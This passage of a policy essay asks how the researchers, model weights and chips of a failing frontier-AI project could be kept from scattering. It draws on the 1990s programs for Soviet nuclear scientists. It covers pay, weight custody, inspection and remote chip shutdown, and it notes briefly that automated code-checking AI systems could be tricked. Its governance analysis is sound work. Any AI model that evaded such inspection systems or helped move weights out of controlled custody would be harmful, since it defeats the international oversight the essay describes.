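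In 2025 Meta reportedly offered top researchers signing bonuses of up to $100 million. The head of OpenAI and a co-founder of Anthropic confirmed that Meta was making offers, but a Meta spokesman denied that anyone had received a bonus of that size (宁, 2026, *AI 人才的天价年薪，定价权握在买方账本手里*).

High pay has not kept AI staff from changing employers. Meta hired 778 research scientists in a year and lost 785, according to figures that 宁 cites. Anthropic's researchers had a median tenure of 0.8 years, partly because the company had more than doubled its research staff. In China, Tech星球's *字节腾讯阿里AI人才大迁徙* (2026) counted more than 100 moves by senior AI staff in a year. Nearly 70 people left ByteDance's main model-building team, about 30 of them for the same rival, which ChinaTechNews identifies as Tencent.

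Strong demand would therefore remove most of the danger that an enclave's staff become destitute, but would also make it easy for them to scatter. Chinese researchers use the word "recipe" for the knowledge a departing colleague takes along. It includes the model's size, the mix of training data and the tricks that made the training work. 智能涌现 reports that Zhou Chang, who had led the training of models for images and text at Alibaba, joined ByteDance in 2024 and quickly helped it make a breakthrough in the same field. Some people give away a recipe without changing jobs, by describing their team's methods in a job interview, and an enclave researcher who was only looking for work could do the same.

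#### Contracts and prosecutions

Employment contracts can offer some protection against staff taking secrets to a competitor, but California, where several leading AI companies have their headquarters, does not enforce most non-compete agreements. In Britain, Google DeepMind has reportedly held some departing staff to non-compete terms of up to a year while continuing to pay them. This may be the best model for emergency pay at an enclave. Chinese models are only months behind American ones, so many secrets would lose their value during that year, before a competitor could use them. The arrangement would work less well if the enclave were years ahead.

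Prosecution is slower. Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, began copying confidential files about the company's AI computing systems in 2022. Prosecutors charged him in March 2024, and a San Francisco jury convicted him in January 2026. The case may deter others, but the conviction came more than three years after the copying began, in a country with working courts and a cooperative victim. A collapsing state would be unlikely to do as well.

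The job offers might also stop. 宁 argues that today's pay depends on how much cash employers have. The four largest cloud companies plan to spend more than $700 billion this year on data centers and chips, and Amazon's investment is about to exceed the cash its operations bring in. A financial crash could weaken a government and the AI companies together, and the enclave's staff would then lose their outside offers just as their wages stopped. Most could probably still find ordinary software work, which few people in Sarov could have done in 1996.

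#### The bill for 2,000 researchers

The table compares the cost of paying 2,000 people for a year at four rates. The first is the average that senior scientists earned from American-funded ISTC work in 2000. The Chinese salaries are converted at 7.2 yuan to the dollar.

| Rate | Per person | 2,000 people |
|---|---|---|
| ISTC grant, 2000 | $1,500 | $3 million |
| Algorithm researcher in China, early 2026 | $124,000 | $248 million |
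| AI scientist or team leader in China, early 2026 | $221,000 | $443 million |
| Average Anthropic employee, third quarter of 2026 | $1.28 million | $2.57 billion |

At Anthropic's rate, one year would cost about 850 times as much as the ISTC's payments and three times the center's total grants between 1994 and 2010.

Part of the gap comes from comparing unlike figures. American prices have roughly doubled since 2000, and the ISTC paid its scientists for only about 70 days of a 220-day working year. Adjusting for both raises the $3 million to about $19 million, still less than a tenth of the lowest AI estimate. The ISTC scientists also had a state salary, however small, while an enclave's staff might have no other income. The Anthropic average also includes people who are not researchers.

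All four rates leave out equipment, which was a modest expense for the ISTC. But AI researchers need chips, which could cost more than their pay.

A payer would not have to match Anthropic's pay for everyone. Paying everyone the average Chinese researcher's rate for six months would cost $124 million, which a large government could raise quickly. But that would be a poor offer to anyone an American company wanted to hire, and those are probably the people who know most. Politics might be a bigger obstacle than money. Some members of Congress objected to paying Russian weapons scientists $20 a day, and Congress would presumably object more to making foreign engineers rich.

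Money may also be the wrong inducement for the best researchers. 虎嗅网 reports that they usually care more about computing power, the direction of the research and whom they will work for. If that is right, an enclave that could keep its chips running might keep its leading researchers for a while even if it paid them late, because they could continue the work that worried everyone else.

### Custody of weights and chips

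Securing the weights would have to come first, because a government can pay late wages eventually but nobody can recall a stolen copy of a file. The project could keep very few copies of the weights, encrypt them, and divide the keys among people who would have to act together to use them. These measures would play the role that fences and cameras played in protecting Russian plutonium. They would not be expensive, but they would need to be in place before loyalties began to shift.

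Chips are bulky, so outsiders could guard them more easily. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would put inspectors and tamper-proof cameras in every large AI data center, and might add a way to disable chips remotely. If inspectors could no longer tell what the chips were doing, the operator would have to switch them off and let inspectors confirm that they stayed off. Scher and colleagues designed these rules to catch cheating by a government in control of its territory, but the rules could also help if a government was losing control, provided inspectors could still get in safely. A remote switch would be especially useful then, although whoever captured its controls could use it too.

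Shutting down the enclave would not stop people who had left with its methods. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites an estimate that about half of the new methods behind two well-known models took the equivalent of fewer than eight H100 chips to develop. Scher knows of no reliable way to find every cluster that small. Proving that a method works in a very large model takes far more chips, which would be easier to detect.

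The United States also bought uranium from Russian weapons after Russia had diluted it, which gave Russia a reason to give it up. A foreign government could try to buy an enclave's weights in the same way, or pay the sponsor to delete them. However, weights can be copied, unlike uranium, so the seller could secretly keep a copy. Buying the chips would be safer, because the buyer could take them away.

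### Civilian jobs

Most attempts to create businesses in the nuclear cities failed. The exception was an American computer company that hired programmers in Sarov. AI work is also mostly software, so an enclave's staff would already have skills that such a company could use.

Demand for such work is also growing. The headhunter who spoke to Tech星球 said fewer Chinese teams were building their own general-purpose models. Some people leaving the big companies were starting businesses that apply AI to particular tasks, and others were joining traditional industries. According to ChinaTechNews, about a dozen Chinese companies can still afford to spend heavily on the first stage of training. An enclave researcher who wanted to leave frontier work would probably find plenty of employers.

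Keeping civilian work civilian would be harder in AI than it was in the Soviet weapons programs. A warhead designer who spent half the year looking for leaks in gas pipelines was not improving warheads, but a researcher who makes a medical model learn faster may have found a way to make every model learn faster. Scher and colleagues would encourage work on medical diagnosis, drug discovery, materials and robots for specific tasks, as long as it did not advance general abilities. An international body would set that limit and revise it as the technology changed. The ISTC's reviewers made a similar judgment when they rejected the rocket that could launch several satellites, but AI reviewers would face many more borderline cases.

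Jobs for researchers would also matter less as AI took over more of the research. Scher points out that most AI research today needs both human experts and computing power, but that computing power alone could eventually be enough. A program could then employ every former researcher without addressing the main danger.

### What proposed agreements would do with former researchers

An international halt would deliberately end AI researchers' current jobs, but its advocates have written much more about monitoring these researchers than about supporting them. Scher and colleagues recommend incentives as well as penalties, but their articles on research do not guarantee anyone an income.

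The draft agreement would let American and Chinese officials interview people who had worked on restricted topics, with the researcher's own government present to prevent misconduct. Officials would also keep track of where these people worked. Article IX of a related treaty draft, from *If Anyone Builds It*, would extend this to their "whereabouts". The ISTC knew how its grant holders spent the days it funded, but it did not track their movements, and they had chosen to apply.

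Scher and colleagues would protect people who report violations by canceling any confidentiality agreement that stood in their way, banning retaliation, and offering asylum to them and their families. Scher suggests adding rewards like those of the American financial regulator, which gives informants 10 to 30 percent of the fines it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. The programs of the 1990s had nothing comparable. A reward might have been a cheap way to learn about people like Rubtsov, and it would suit a failing enclave because the person with the information could claim it from abroad. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* also includes formal channels for dissent, which might reveal a problem before anyone had to flee.

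#### Liberty and enforcement

Scher and colleagues accept that a government could abuse these powers, but think a race to superintelligence carries a much greater risk of authoritarian rule. The comparison is reasonable for someone who expects the race to end that way. It will not persuade people who doubt that superintelligence is near, though they would live under the same surveillance. Scher lists 28 ways to check that nobody is doing banned research, including lie detectors, monitoring software and sting operations in which officials pose as recruiters. He warns that governments could use some of them for political repression or to suppress legitimate science.

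Enforcement would also be difficult. Scher informally estimates that a legal ban would reduce total effort on frontier research to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level. If 5,000 people did this work before the ban, the equivalent of 50 to 500 would continue. Most estimates of how many people are critical to building a leading model are below 500, though a hidden group would have far fewer chips.

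The bigger problem for an enclave is that its own government would have to do much of the enforcing, since interviews, penalties and job monitoring all depend on police, courts and honest officials. Russia kept these through the 1990s, but a government that had split up or lost a civil war might not.

### The host government's consent

The International Science and Technology Center (ISTC) depended on Russia's consent from its first project to its last. The sponsor of an isolated AI project would have at least as much power to refuse a similar program. It would also have a better reason, because an auditor who understood AI might leave with an important method, while an auditor who visited Sarov could not leave with a warhead.

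Automated checking might reduce this problem. Scher describes AI systems that would read an organization's code and report to inspectors only whether it broke the rules. An outside payer could use the same approach to confirm that its money supported permitted work, without seeing how the work was done. This is still only an idea, and inspectors would need to be sure that the system had read the right code and that nobody had tricked it.

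The best time to get consent for emergency access would be when the enclave is founded. An international project could specify in its charter who might enter in an emergency, who would pay the staff and what would happen to the weights if a member left. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* recommends planning from the beginning for what comes after AGI, and planning for the sponsor's failure as well would take little more effort. A charter could not force a new government to comply, but it could avoid the kind of negotiations that delayed the ISTC for years.

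### Exit controls

Since early 2026, China has limited foreign trips by leading AI staff at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek, according to unnamed Bloomberg sources cited in InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026). In September, Bloomberg reported that the spouses and children of certain AI and chip executives also needed Beijing's permission, even for short trips. Monitor's *Največji strokovnjaki za umetno inteligenco ne smejo potovati v tujino* notes that such restrictions are not new in China. They resemble Russia's rules for its nuclear specialists, which also restricted families.

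Under separate border rules that took effect on 15 September 2026, China can bar its citizens from leaving the country if they break the rules on technology exports in a way that endangers industrial or technological security, according to ABC News' *China can block citizens from leaving over national security* (2026). China's internet regulator said the rules would not affect ordinary travelers. Many people were still worried, and one Beijing resident described social media "full of posts warning about Sept. 15" in ChinaTechNews' *Beijing further tightens exit-and-entry rules* (2026).

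Exit controls probably did more than grants to keep Russian weapons designers at home, but they would do less for an enclave, because they do not stop people from sending files or making telephone calls. They could also backfire. Bloomberg expects China's limits to make ambitious specialists choose between staying for good and leaving early, before they know enough for the state to stop them. An enclave known to trap its staff would have trouble recruiting, especially when private companies were offering millions.

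These limits also raise a moral objection. Unlike a travel ban on a convicted smuggler, they restrict people who have done nothing wrong, because of their expertise. A researcher might fairly agree to a fixed period without foreign travel in return for high pay, as many people with security clearances accept restrictions. An indefinite ban imposed afterward, and on families, is much harder to defend.

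### Deciding when to stop

The State Department's criteria for ending ISTC support, such as regular salaries, would be a sensible start for deciding when to end support for an enclave's staff. But they would be incomplete, because a well-paid AI researcher can still spread secrets by taking an ordinary job. A better test might be whether outsiders had already discovered what the staff knew. With competitors only months behind, most support could end after a year or two.

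Under a halt, the same knowledge would stay valuable for much longer. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* examines arrangements in which governments raise a cap on training once they have met an agreed condition, and payments to former researchers could fall as the cap rose. But Scher and colleagues think a halt might have to last for decades. Supporting 2,000 people for 20 years at the average Chinese researcher's rate would cost about $5 billion, though most would retrain or retire long before the 20 years were up, as most Soviet weapons scientists had by 2010.

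### How help could do harm

Money for wages could keep a dangerous project going. The ISTC's donors could tolerate some indirect subsidy to Sarov because they did not expect Russia to stop making warheads. Donors to an AI project may fear the research itself. If they paid the staff of an enclave that was still training more capable models, its government could spend the savings on electricity for the training. Donors could insist that training stop before they sent any money, but a government that saw the project as its last source of power would probably refuse. Aid could also keep a brutal government in office by letting it pay both its researchers and its army when it could otherwise afford only one.

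Suspicion of spying would be worse than in the 1990s, and more often justified. The United States had little to learn from Russia about warheads, but the governments most able to rescue an isolated AI project would probably have AI projects of their own. Their companies would also want to hire its staff. A government with no AI industry, or a private foundation like the one Soros started, would be a more credible funder, though few foundations could afford AI researchers' higher salaries.

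None of the measures aimed at researchers would restrain the government sponsoring the project. A bankrupt government with a very capable AI could sell copies to several buyers at once. It could also use the AI directly, for example to break into foreign banks, which no government could do with a warhead. It would be most tempted when it was weakest, and the threat of sanctions might work no better than it did on Russian sellers in the 1990s. Other governments might have to outbid the buyers and pay the sponsor to give up its chips before it found another use for them.
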